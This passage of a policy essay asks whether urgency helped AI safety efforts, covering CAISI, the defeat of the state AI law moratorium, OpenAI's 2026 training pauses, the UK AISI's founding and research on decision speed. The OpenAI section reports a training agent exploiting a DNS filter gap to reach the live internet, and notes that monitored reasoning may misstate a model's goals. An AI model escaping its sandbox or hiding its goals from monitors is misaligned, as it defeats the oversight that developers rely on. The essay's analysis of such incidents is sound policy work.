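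In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test models, but its job was now to serve as the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, examine foreign rivals' models and oppose burdensome rules abroad.

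In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre was renamed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies had yet to make the change.

A new director of CAISI lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of AISI's.

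The centre may also be losing its independence. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to the White House informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, but if the centre keeps withholding its results, outsiders will find it hard to tell which has.

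Some work continues. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a test that helps government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the centre. In September the White House demanded that American officials test new models before the British did, which also suggests that it values early testing.

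The centre also has support from OpenAI, which has asked policymakers to give it more money and backing. The endorsement is useful because the centre tests OpenAI's models, but OpenAI may also prefer a small federal tester to fifty state regulators. In June a House committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would protect the centre from being abolished by a single signature, as the executive order was, but it would not ensure that a president appoints a good director.

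AISI started just as quickly, also without its own legislation, but it kept its chair and much of its early leadership. A quick start therefore cannot explain the difference, and money and political backing are more plausible explanations.

### The fight over state AI laws

The next case was a campaign to stop a ban on state AI laws. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, floated the ban in May 2025, and House Republicans put a ten-year version into the president's budget bill. Supporters thought differing state rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Altman told Cruz it was "very difficult to imagine" how companies would comply with fifty sets of rules, according to PBS.

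The ban passed the House that month. The Senate committee's version, which Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* dates to 5 June, was milder. It would have denied states that regulated AI access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025), but states willing to forgo the money could have kept their laws.

Opponents had about seven weeks, on a timetable they had not chosen. On the last weekend of June, Cruz agreed a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the ban. Blackburn abandoned the compromise that Monday and became a lead sponsor of an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate passed the amendment at about 4:30 the next morning, 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The vote was 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina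 voting to keep the ban.

The margin makes the victory look easier than it was. The Republican majority was so slim that a handful of dissenters could sink the ban (CalMatters, 2025). Once Blackburn had changed sides, few senators had reason to go on record for an unpopular measure that was going to lose. The outcome depended on a few Republican votes and was still uncertain the day before.

The coalition against the ban was broad. More than 260 state legislators objected to it, as did attorneys general, privacy regulators, consumer groups and AI safety advocates. StateScoop quotes the association of state technology officers calling the vote "a big win for the states". Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia and usually a close ally of the president, also opposed the ban. According to Andrews, she was among the House members who threatened to vote against the final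 bill if the ban stayed in.

Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told The Markup (2025) that pressure from a wide range of advocacy groups was key to the ban's defeat. Winters represents one of those groups, so he has an interest in crediting them. But his account fits a News From The States report that the ban lost support among lawmakers, state officials and campaigners from the time it was introduced.

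AI safety groups probably deserve a modest share of the credit for the moratorium's defeat. The Republicans who broke ranks talked mostly about fake videos of real people, lost jobs and the rights of states. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. None of these arguments depends on AI threatening human survival. Safety groups added lobbying and public pressure to a campaign that already had strong arguments and much larger member organizations. They may have changed one of the few votes that mattered, but only a senator's own account could show it.

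Opponents of a federal ban on state AI laws gained a lot from its defeat. In 2025, California and New York passed laws that require developers of the largest models to have plans to prevent a catastrophe. A strict federal ban could have blocked such laws, and the milder Senate version would have imposed a financial cost on states that passed them. In June 2026, Illinois legislators sent their governor a similar bill that would also require an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The legislature passed the bill almost unanimously, with Republican votes.

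Trump reopened the question on 11 December 2025 by signing an executive order against state AI laws. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and it threatened to withhold broadband funding and other grants from states that kept such laws. The White House said it would spare laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. California had passed more AI laws than any other state and had the most to lose, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

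An executive order can direct federal officials, but it cannot cancel a state law. That is the central complaint of Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025), which criticises headlines announcing that Trump had blocked the states. To cancel a state law, the federal government has to persuade a court or Congress. Six months after the order, the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money, and state lawmakers had introduced more AI bills than the year before. The threat of a lawsuit can still deter a small state, and by October 2026 there was a court fight over Colorado's law, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an unsigned explainer.

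Congress has come back to the idea too. In June, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* on a bipartisan House proposal that would override state rules and put several federal AI programmes into law. Leading Democrats and Republicans criticised it harshly. The campaigners of 2025 won what they wanted but have had to keep defending it. Anyone who calls the vote a lasting success is partly predicting how the courts and Congress will act.

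### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI had already slowed down once in the summer of 2026, after a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said that these developments had "added urgency" to the company's work on safeguards. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

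In this case the pressure led OpenAI to stop, whereas critics of urgency mostly describe people who rush into things. The company used the time to tighten the isolation of its research computers and extend its monitoring. If the new system raises an alarm and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. One reason for caution about such monitoring, Fortune (2026) reports, is that the reasoning a model writes out does not always describe its goals accurately. The monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses.

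These measures did not prevent the next incident. On 20 September an AI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, not the live internet. It found a gap in the filter on the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of those models with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and making further attempts to break its own defences. It ended the pause on 1 October.

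During the pause, OpenAI also published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed that developers be required to write a safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In its own safety case before the incident, OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. A written argument can help staff notice such a mistake, but only if somebody tests it.

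Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". This is plausible because rivals could keep training, but they were also arguing for shared limits, under which OpenAI would not be the only company held back.

Under the one-year standard, nobody can give the pause later credit before October 2027. The delay matters because the main questions are still open. The closed gap may not have been the only one, since the August repairs did not prevent September's escape. OpenAI has also not yet had to decide whether to stop when stopping would mean, for example, missing a product launch in the weeks before a stock market listing.

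It is also unclear whether the pauses influenced anyone else. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary and pointed to a 186-page risk report. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it was delaying work on its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic may have followed OpenAI's example, but Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Amodei's main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no specific incident had prompted the delay.

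The verdicts below compare what each action had achieved by early December 2026 with what its organisers wanted. "Partly met" is generous to the pause letter, because it gives credit for the public debate FLI wanted even though FLI did not get the pause.

| Action | Start and finish | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's pause letter | GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023 to publication on 22 March | Aim partly met | No laboratory paused, but fears about AI became easier to voice |
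| Statement on extinction risk | Published 30 May 2023, ten weeks after FLI's letter | Aim met | Leading scientists and company heads publicly shared the concern, though governments do not treat it like nuclear war |
| White House commitments | 4 May to 21 July 2023 | Aim partly met | Companies made the promises, but no agency had the job of checking them |
| Biden's executive order | July to 30 October 2023 | Reversed | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, though some of the agencies' work survived |
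| US AI Safety Institute | 1 November 2023 to February 2024 | Aim partly met | It still exists, but with a different purpose, no permanent head and no recent published reports |
| Campaign against the ban on state AI laws | May to 1 July 2025 | Aim met | The Senate removed the ban and states kept legislating, though the December 2025 order reopened the dispute |
| OpenAI's training pause | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Too early to say | Nobody yet knows whether the repairs will hold or whether OpenAI would stop again at a higher cost |

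## Did speed help, or would a slower start have done as well?

AISI went from a funding announcement to a launch in less than eight months, and by 2026 many people thought it the best body of its kind. Its speed may not explain that reputation, because Britain also started before most other countries, had a keen prime minister, spent far more than anyone else, and had one of the world's leading AI companies in its capital. With one country and at least six plausible causes, nobody can measure how much each contributed, but comparisons with other institutes, slower laws and private firms narrow the range of plausible answers. Speed probably mattered most because a general election was coming, and it explains much less about why AISI's work is good.

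### Six causes at once

| Possible cause | Evidence that would tell it apart |
|---|---|
| Speed | Two institutes with the same start date, money and backing, of which the quicker one did better |
| Earliness | An institute that started early, grew slowly and still led the field |
| A prime minister's backing | A fall in AISI's freedom or quality after its patron left office |
| Money | A quick institute that achieved little on a small budget |
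| Talent in London | Recruits who mostly lived there already and would not have moved |
| Earlier research and proposals | Quick results where tests already existed, and slow ones where they did not |

In 2026, Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, attributed its success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talented people in comments to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. Bradley did not mention speed, but a team with those four advantages would naturally move fast. Money and backing may have helped partly by making the team quick, in which case speed was one of the ways they worked. To judge whether speed helped, we would therefore need to compare AISI with a team that had the same money and support but moved more slowly.

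No otherwise identical team started more slowly than Britain's, but the American institute is a fairly close comparison. The US announced it a day before Britain announced AISI, and TIME put its budget at about a tenth of the British one. It did not start especially slowly. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison from the Centre for Future Generations, counted 74 days from the naming of the American institute's leader to the hiring of Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, as its head of AI safety. The British Taskforce took 81 days from its chair's appointment to its first progress report. These are different milestones, and the Taskforce had a head start of several months, but the Americans were not far behind once they had a leader. By late 2024 the two institutes were testing a version of Claude together. They fared differently later, and the difference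 in money and political support explains that better than the Taskforce's head start.

Some evidence also counts against the value of starting early. The Centre for Future Generations warned that "speed isn't everything", because some AI companies had said they worked with AISI for the quality of its work and not because it came first. This is only an anecdote from unnamed companies, and an institute that starts early has more time to become good. Singapore is a better test case. It gave the job of safety institute to a centre that had existed since 2022, and by 2024 that centre had tested a frontier model for weaknesses. Singapore got this early result without rushing to build a new organisation, though its institute has never had AISI's reputation.

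AISI did not stall after its founder, Sunak, lost office in July 2024. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became an AI adviser to the next prime minister, Keir Starmer, according to The New York Times. In April 2026 Labour's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). So AISI could do without Sunak's backing, but it has always had a prime minister's support, and whether it could do without any is unknown.

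Being in London helped AISI recruit, but it wasn't the only attraction. AISI hired from Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in the city, whereas the American institute had offices in Maryland and Colorado, far from the San Francisco companies whose staff it needed. But Xander Davies, who leads AISI's attacks on models' safeguards, is an American who chose London over a technology job in San Francisco. People will apparently move overseas for the right job, so a government without a company like DeepMind in its country could still hire some of them.

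There is decent evidence that earlier research mattered. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, AISI's departing chief scientist, explained how its work differs from one risk to another. Where developers agree about the danger and have already built defences, as with safeguards against biological misuse, AISI can try to break them. Loss of control was harder because when AISI began studying ways to contain an AI system that might work against its users, no developer had such defences in place, so researchers had to invent some before they could attack them. AISI's best-known results, on safeguards and hacking, come from areas where other people had already worked out much of the method, and a quick start would have achieved less in a field without that earlier work.

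### An open window

The American political scientist John Kingdon wrote the best-known account of why governments suddenly act on a problem after ignoring it for years. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he conducted about 250 interviews on health and transport with people in and around the US federal government. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. Problems gain officials' attention through crises or alarming figures. Specialists work on proposals, often long before anyone in power wants one. Politics changes with elections, appointments and the public mood. Kingdon called a short period when all three coincide a policy window, and the people who usually have to join them policy entrepreneurs.

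Britain in the spring of 2023 fits this account well. The problem came from ChatGPT, whose release the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology later called "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Sunak met the heads of three AI companies that May and told The New York Times that the pace of development had surprised "even them". Proposals were also available. In 2021 the researchers Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark had argued that governments should build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI systems. Sunak wanted Britain to lead in technology and had the vaccine taskforce as a model. Hogarth, a business entrepreneur, was also a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense. That April he had published an essay in the Financial Times arguing that the race to what he called God-like AI needed to slow down.

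Kingdon argues that people need to act quickly once a policy window opens, because it closes when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, when key people leave, or when attention moves elsewhere. But the proposal they put forward may have taken many years to prepare. Whittlestone and Clark were early and did not need to hurry. Kingdon's account supports slow preparation at least as much as it supports urgency.

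In hindsight, almost any successful policy will turn out to have had a problem, a proposal and a willing politician, so finding all three in 2023 proves little. A stricter test is whether the opportunity later disappeared. Irving thought the scope for useful government action on AI in Britain had seemed to contract after 2023 but had recently "expanded enormously". A government that did nothing in 2023 would therefore have had another chance in 2026, but it would have spent that chance recruiting, while AISI already had people who could test Mythos.

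### Three alternative histories

The dates in what follows are facts, but the consequences are inference.

If Sunak had started the same plan exactly a year later, it would almost certainly have stalled. He called the general election on 22 May 2024, so his meeting with the company heads would have fallen two days into the campaign. The appointment of a chair would have fallen on 18 June, 16 days before the vote, when British governments by convention put off important appointments.

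Labour might then have revived it, because officials enforcing its promised rules would have needed someone who could test the models. But in August 2024 the new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying that nobody had set the money aside. It revived the Edinburgh machine the following year. A Taskforce that existed mainly as an announcement could easily have faced a similar delay. By July 2024 the real AISI had staff, a budget in use and published results, which made it much harder to shelve.

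A one-year delay would have made little difference to direct results. TIME reported in January 2025 that AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two people who knew about the Gemini test said it had found no significant new risks. Later results look more valuable. According to CEPA, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 in 2025 that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and OpenAI released the model only after they had all been fixed. An institute one year younger could probably have found many of the same weaknesses and tested Mythos in 2026, though with a less experienced team. If the election had turned one year's delay into three, the institute would have missed both the GPT-5 and Mythos tests.

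Next, suppose ministers had started in April 2023 but built slowly, advertising every post and settling the terms of access before announcing anything. They would probably have avoided the embarrassing request for model weights, because experienced testers could have told them that a chat interface was enough. But they would also have missed some opportunities. Irving officially started in April 2024, and within days colleagues asked for help with the technical wording of the commitments companies were about to make at Seoul. An institute built more slowly might not yet have had anyone to ask.

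Irving also describes how AISI used its unusual freedom within government to produce early results, which led officials to give it more freedom and made later work easier. A slower team would have had less to show when Labour took office and would have had to argue for its privileges with new ministers. This is the best argument for building quickly, but it supports finishing something useful before the election, not necessarily before November 2023, and a team that took six months longer would still have been ready in time.

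The last alternative is a Taskforce without a summit. AISI would probably still exist, since ministers had funded the Taskforce six weeks before Sunak announced the summit, but its launch might have slipped into 2024. Sunak would also have had less to offer the company heads in May 2023, when he asked for early access to their models and invited them to the summit at the same meeting. They might have agreed without the invitation, but a place beside world leaders was an attractive offer.

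It is unclear whether the summit deadline made the team work faster. The team's total research experience tripled in the seven weeks before the last pre-summit report, then rose by only 12% in the next three months. The team may have hurried to meet the deadline and then slowed down, or it may have hired the easiest recruits first. Testing has deadlines even without a summit, because testers have to find a model's problems before the company releases it.

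### Slower laws in Brussels and Sacramento

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The draft sorted AI by its use, such as hiring or medical devices, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added some during the negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace them with codes of conduct, but negotiators agreed on binding rules that December. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, more than five years after its proposal.

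The result has legal force that AISI lacks. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, examine a model and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the Commission could not enforce any of this until AISI had been testing models for two and a half years.

Slowness helped the EU partly by luck. Legislators were still arguing over the Act when ChatGPT arrived, which let them fill a large gap that the law would have had if they had finished it in 2022. The EU's early start did not ensure that it worked on the right problem, or give it a good testing team. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the Commission's AI Office, which doubles as the EU's safety institute, still had no chief scientist and no head for its safety unit more than 104 days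 after its launch.

The British and European efforts differed in much more than speed. Twenty-seven governments and an elected parliament had to agree on the Act, while Sunak needed only his cabinet's support. The EU's market is also much larger than Britain's, so companies have more reason to obey its rules rather than withdraw. A British law would not automatically have had the same force, even if it had been written slowly. The AI Office also has to police the companies whose cooperation it wants, which may make trust harder to build, and it would have had that duty even if it had been set up quickly.

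California's experience offers some support for a slower start. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down, and it would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it that August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. He asked a group of experts to study the subject, and they published their final report in June 2025. Wiener wrote many of its ideas into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

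SB 53 moved through the legislature only slightly more slowly than SB 1047 had, with each bill taking seven to nine months from introduction to the governor's desk. The extra time came between the bills, and the experts used it to give Newsom proposals he could accept without seeming to reverse himself. Wiener also asked for much less. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It drops SB 1047's compulsory audits and shutdown requirement and limits fines to $1 million per violation. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only lukewarm support, endorsed SB 53.

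The report may have improved the law, or Newsom may have signed SB 53 mainly because its terms were weaker than SB 1047's. He would probably have signed a similar bill in 2024 if Wiener had offered one, though that is a guess. People who thought SB 1047 was about right could also say that the wait produced a worse law.

The fast and slow approaches also seem to have helped each other. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, calls for companies to write safety frameworks, and SB 53 does much the same. Several companies had published such documents before Bletchley, and more promised them at Seoul. Legislators therefore had working examples, and companies found it harder to call the idea impossible.

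### Fast decisions in firms

Management researchers have compared quick and slow organisations more carefully than anyone has compared AI policies. For *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989), Kathleen Eisenhardt studied eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, when the industry was changing quickly. Her team interviewed all 53 top managers at the firms, asking for facts and dates more than opinions, and reconstructed one or two major decisions per firm, such as whether to change strategy or develop a new product. Four firms took between six weeks and four months to decide, while the other four took between six and 18 months.

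Eisenhardt found that firms that decided quickly used at least as much information as slower ones, though most researchers had expected them to use less and consult fewer people. The fast firms used current information about sales, operations and competitors, while slower firms relied more on plans and forecasts. Fast deciders compared several alternatives at once, asked everyone for advice but listened mainly to one or two experienced colleagues, and had a way of ending arguments when consensus failed. They also linked each decision to budgets and schedules. One fast firm chose a new strategy and a new product, scheduled three product releases and rewrote its budget in six weeks, while a slower firm spent 18 months just choosing a strategy.

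The slow firms were the ones that made snap decisions. One chief executive left a question unresolved for a year and then chose a product that nobody had seriously analysed. A team can deliberate well in six weeks, and one that takes a year may still rush the decision at the end.

Eisenhardt also reported that the fast firms performed better, though she called that evidence "tenuous". She studied only eight firms, in a single industry, and good managers might cause both quick decisions and good results. She acknowledged that an impulsive chief executive might make fatal errors. She also measured time only up to the commitment to act, whereas most of the speed AISI is known for came afterwards, in hiring and building.

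Like the fast firms, the Taskforce had experienced outside advisers, and its organisers planned the budget, the hiring and the summit together. The request for model weights did not fit the pattern, because officials do not seem to have first compared it with simpler kinds of access. If Eisenhardt is right, the mistake came from how they made the decision rather than how quickly they made it.

*The speed trap* (Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning, 2002) followed one Internet start-up for 19 months and found that each round of quick decisions created pressure for the next. Some of the firm's need for speed therefore came from its own earlier emphasis on speed, although managers usually attribute such pressure to the outside world. The firm eventually went bankrupt, according to *Deciding Fast* (Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, 2020), but many Internet start-ups of that period failed whether they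 moved fast or slowly. A single case can show that such a trap is possible, but not how common it is.

Sunak created some of his own pressure by choosing a summit date that came before officials had settled the testing agreement. AISI does not seem to have done the same, since most of its later pressure came from companies that released models whether or not anyone was ready to test them.

Larger studies suggest that speed helps, but only modestly. Kolev, Dykes and colleagues (2025), in *Fast or Slow?*, combined 127 studies and found that firms' performance had an average association of 0.21 with how fast they make decisions and 0.22 with how fast they carry them out. If these are ordinary correlations, speed accounts statistically for only 4 or 5% of the variation in performance. The association also varied with circumstances.

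The benefit of speed depends partly on how easily a firm can recover from mistakes. Shepherd and colleagues surveyed top managers about one strategic decision at each of 117 British firms, asking different managers about its speed and its quality. How much speed helped depended heavily on whether the firm's environment had plentiful resources and room to grow. They argue that a firm with money to spare can reverse a bad choice, while a poor one may not survive it. Surveys like this can't prove cause, and findings about firms may not apply to ministries. Still, AISI had secure funding and few rivals, and on this theory a quick start should be safest in those conditions.

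### Which mistakes could someone still fix?

Salamon's two principles in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* concern how long an emergency lasts and how well people know what would fix it. On the first, the British organisers acted fairly sensibly, rushing for a few months and then slowing down. AISI also waited for the person it most wanted. Irving agreed to join in December 2023 but spent the next four months on family travel, wandering around London and a mathematical project. A more hurried institute might have insisted that he start immediately, or hired someone worse.

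The UK's speed was consistent with the second principle, even though nobody knew how to make very advanced AI safe. Salamon warns against giving up general abilities for a narrow plan that may be wrong, and Sunak's team hurried to acquire a general ability, a group of specialists who could study whatever risk turned up. The Centre for Future Generations recommends roughly this approach for governments facing an uncertain technology. It advises them to gather information first, while preparing to intervene quickly once more is known. AISI has gathered information well, but the UK government has been much slower to prepare to intervene.

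A third test is reversibility, meaning how easily someone can correct a bad choice. Hurrying is worthwhile if the expected loss from waiting is greater than the extra chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm from it that nobody can undo. A hurried team will make more mistakes, but if it can fix nearly all of them, even a small benefit from speed may justify hurrying.

Most of the hurried choices at AISI could be reversed. Ministers could have closed the team, replaced its chair or spent the money elsewhere. Officials withdrew the request for weights. Irving's first research group, which worked on structured arguments for safety, soon split into several teams as its members learned which risks needed different methods. The founding of OpenAI, which critics cite as a mistake of urgency, is harder to reverse because the founders of such a company can't undo the effects of training models and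 inspiring competitors.

Some choices were harder to correct. The organisers could not hold the first global summit again with a better guest list. If they had rushed to publish dangerous test details, nobody could have withdrawn them. If companies had handed over their model weights, they could not have been sure of getting every copy back, so their refusal may have kept the government from making its one seriously irreversible mistake.

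The decision to rely on voluntary access shows that a correctable mistake can still do damage if nobody corrects it. Parliament could have changed the decision at any time, but this grew harder as AISI's staff came to depend on friendly relations with the companies. Irving told TIME that such relations were hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. There were many warnings before the dispute of September 2026. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute praised AISI's technical ability but called for a regulator with the power to compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). A few days earlier, researchers had told MPs that the country could not count on continued access to the most advanced systems, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

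### How much can speed explain?

Speed helped substantially in one way, by getting AISI working and publishing results before the July 2024 election. A team that started in April 2023 and took 18 months to set up would still have been incomplete when the new government took office. People in Westminster knew the election had to come by January 2025, so this reason for haste came from the political calendar and would have applied even if advanced AI had been decades away.

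Taking perhaps a year to build the team, rather than under eight months, would probably have worked about as well. The team would have missed a few early tests and the drama of a launch at Bletchley, but it might have secured clearer terms of access. The quality of its work owes more to money, good recruits, freedom within government and methods that others had already developed than to speed. A somewhat slower team would have benefited nearly as much from those advantages, and without them even a fast team would have had little to offer a company with a model to test.

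## Do critics of urgency count only the failures?

Critics of urgency can choose cases by their outcome just as easily as someone who argues from AISI alone. They can collect the AI safety movement's worst decisions and note that the people who made them felt short of time. Most of these critics write mainly about failures, but several also credit successes, and some of their best arguments don't depend on counting cases.

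### What the fast-growing countries had in common

In the 1980s many scholars wanted to know why a few developing countries had grown so much faster than the rest. They usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had kept tight control over workers during their years of fastest growth, so several scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. They also had plausible explanations, such as that a docile workforce attracts foreign investors.

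In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) pointed out that these scholars had collected only half the information they needed because they had selected cases by outcome. They knew what the successful countries shared, but not whether unsuccessful countries shared it too.

To find the other half, Geddes took the developing countries for which the World Bank had data, added Taiwan, and left out a few groups such as communist states and very small countries. She scored each country's treatment of organised labour from 1 to 4, using written criteria and the US government's human rights reports. India scored 1, which meant free unions and fairly frequent legal strikes, and Syria scored 4. When she compared the scores with economic growth from 1960 to 1982, the supposed relationship disappeared. Repression accounted statistically for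 only 7% of the variation in growth, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

Choosing cases by something that tends to go with success causes the same problem. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56% of the variation, which a specialist in the region could easily have taken as strong evidence. But East Asian countries grew by an average of 5.2% a year in that period, against 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region largely meant choosing fast-growing countries. Choosing famous AI safety decisions carries a similar risk, because decisions often become famous by going very well or very badly.

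Geddes showed that the usual evidence gave no good reason to believe the theory. She did not claim to have disproved it, since a fuller analysis might have revealed an effect that her simple comparison hid.

### Forty invented actions

Suppose a movement has taken 40 actions, 30 of them by people who felt that little time remained and ten by people who did not.

| | Urgent | Unhurried | All |
|---|---|---|---|
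| Actions | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Failures | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Successes | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Share that failed | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Urgent actions failed at the same rate as unhurried ones. They account for nine of the 12 failures, or 75%, but also for 75% of all the movement's actions. A critic who lists only the failures may therefore wrongly blame urgency for them.

A defender who lists the 28 successes will find that 21 of them, also 75%, were driven by urgency, and may conclude that urgency gets results. A list of quick successes like AISI and the defeat of the ban on state AI laws is therefore no better evidence about urgency than a list of hurried failures.

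A list of failures can even make urgent actions look more likely to fail when they are less likely to. If only six of the 30 urgent actions had failed, their failure rate would have been 20%, compared with 30% for the non-urgent ones, but two-thirds of the failures would still have been urgent actions.

The lopsided numbers are realistic, because many people in the movement think the decisive years are close and will have felt some urgency about most of what they did. Other people may feel similar urgency. Anna Salamon remarked in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* that people far outside the movement, including Lyft drivers, also seemed to treat lots of things as emergencies worth using up long-term resources for.

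### What insiders call mistakes

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. One standard question was whether there were "any big mistakes the AI safety community has made in the past" or was still making. The table shows how many people raised each main theme, and some raised several.

| Mistake | Interviewees who raised it |
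|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring the leading AI companies into existence | 5 |
| Thinking too little for themselves | 4 |
| Being too close to those companies | 3 |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Neglecting the public and government | 3 |

Urgency is not among these themes. The 17 included two people who later blamed urgency, but McLean reports only other complaints from them. Holly Elmore, who by November 2024 was describing how fear and impatience hurt protest groups, told McLean that members favoured technical solutions partly because they enjoyed technical work. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thought the movement tried too hard to gain power.

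The counts are minimums, since McLean did not discuss every theme with every person. The sample was small, and McLean chose people partly for their variety of opinion and partly because they were easy to reach. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, took part, although many of the interviewees criticised it. The interviews therefore cannot establish that few people in the movement blame urgency, but this mixed group of insiders talked at length about the movement's mistakes and mostly brought up problems other than urgency.

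McLean's interviews also can't show how often the movement's decisions went wrong, because McLean asked about mistakes but not for a matching list of successes. The closest McLean came was asking how the movement would have prevented a catastrophe, if it one day did. One interviewee, Ryan Greenblatt, said that "probably most things people are doing are mistakes", since there was no particular reason to expect this group to set good priorities. If that is true of most groups, a long list of one movement's mistakes doesn't need a special explanation.

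Critics of urgency can reply that it may have led to some of the problems people did complain about, such as insularity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes writing academic papers as a "huge turnoff" for researchers who think human-level AI is getting closer, because papers take time. Two of McLean's interviewees complained about the consequences. Much AI safety research appears only on the movement's own forums, where it usually gets less peer review, and researchers miss out on talent elsewhere in the field.

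There are other explanations, however. Publishing on a forum also spares researchers from fitting their work to academic conventions, which would appeal to them even if advanced AI were fifty years away. Elmore suspected the insularity was deliberate, because rationalists preferred to work with people who saw things their way.

### Do those who blame urgency mention anything that went well?

Ngo's *What just happened* (2026), a series of posts about the past decade of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is one of the most detailed accounts of the movement's failures. He thinks the field set out to make AI safer faster than it made AI more capable, and mostly did the opposite. He partly blames the thought "I need to have impact soon" and a fear of failing that narrowed people's vision. For example, he thinks fear about short timelines has kept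 people from working out exactly what event they are predicting.

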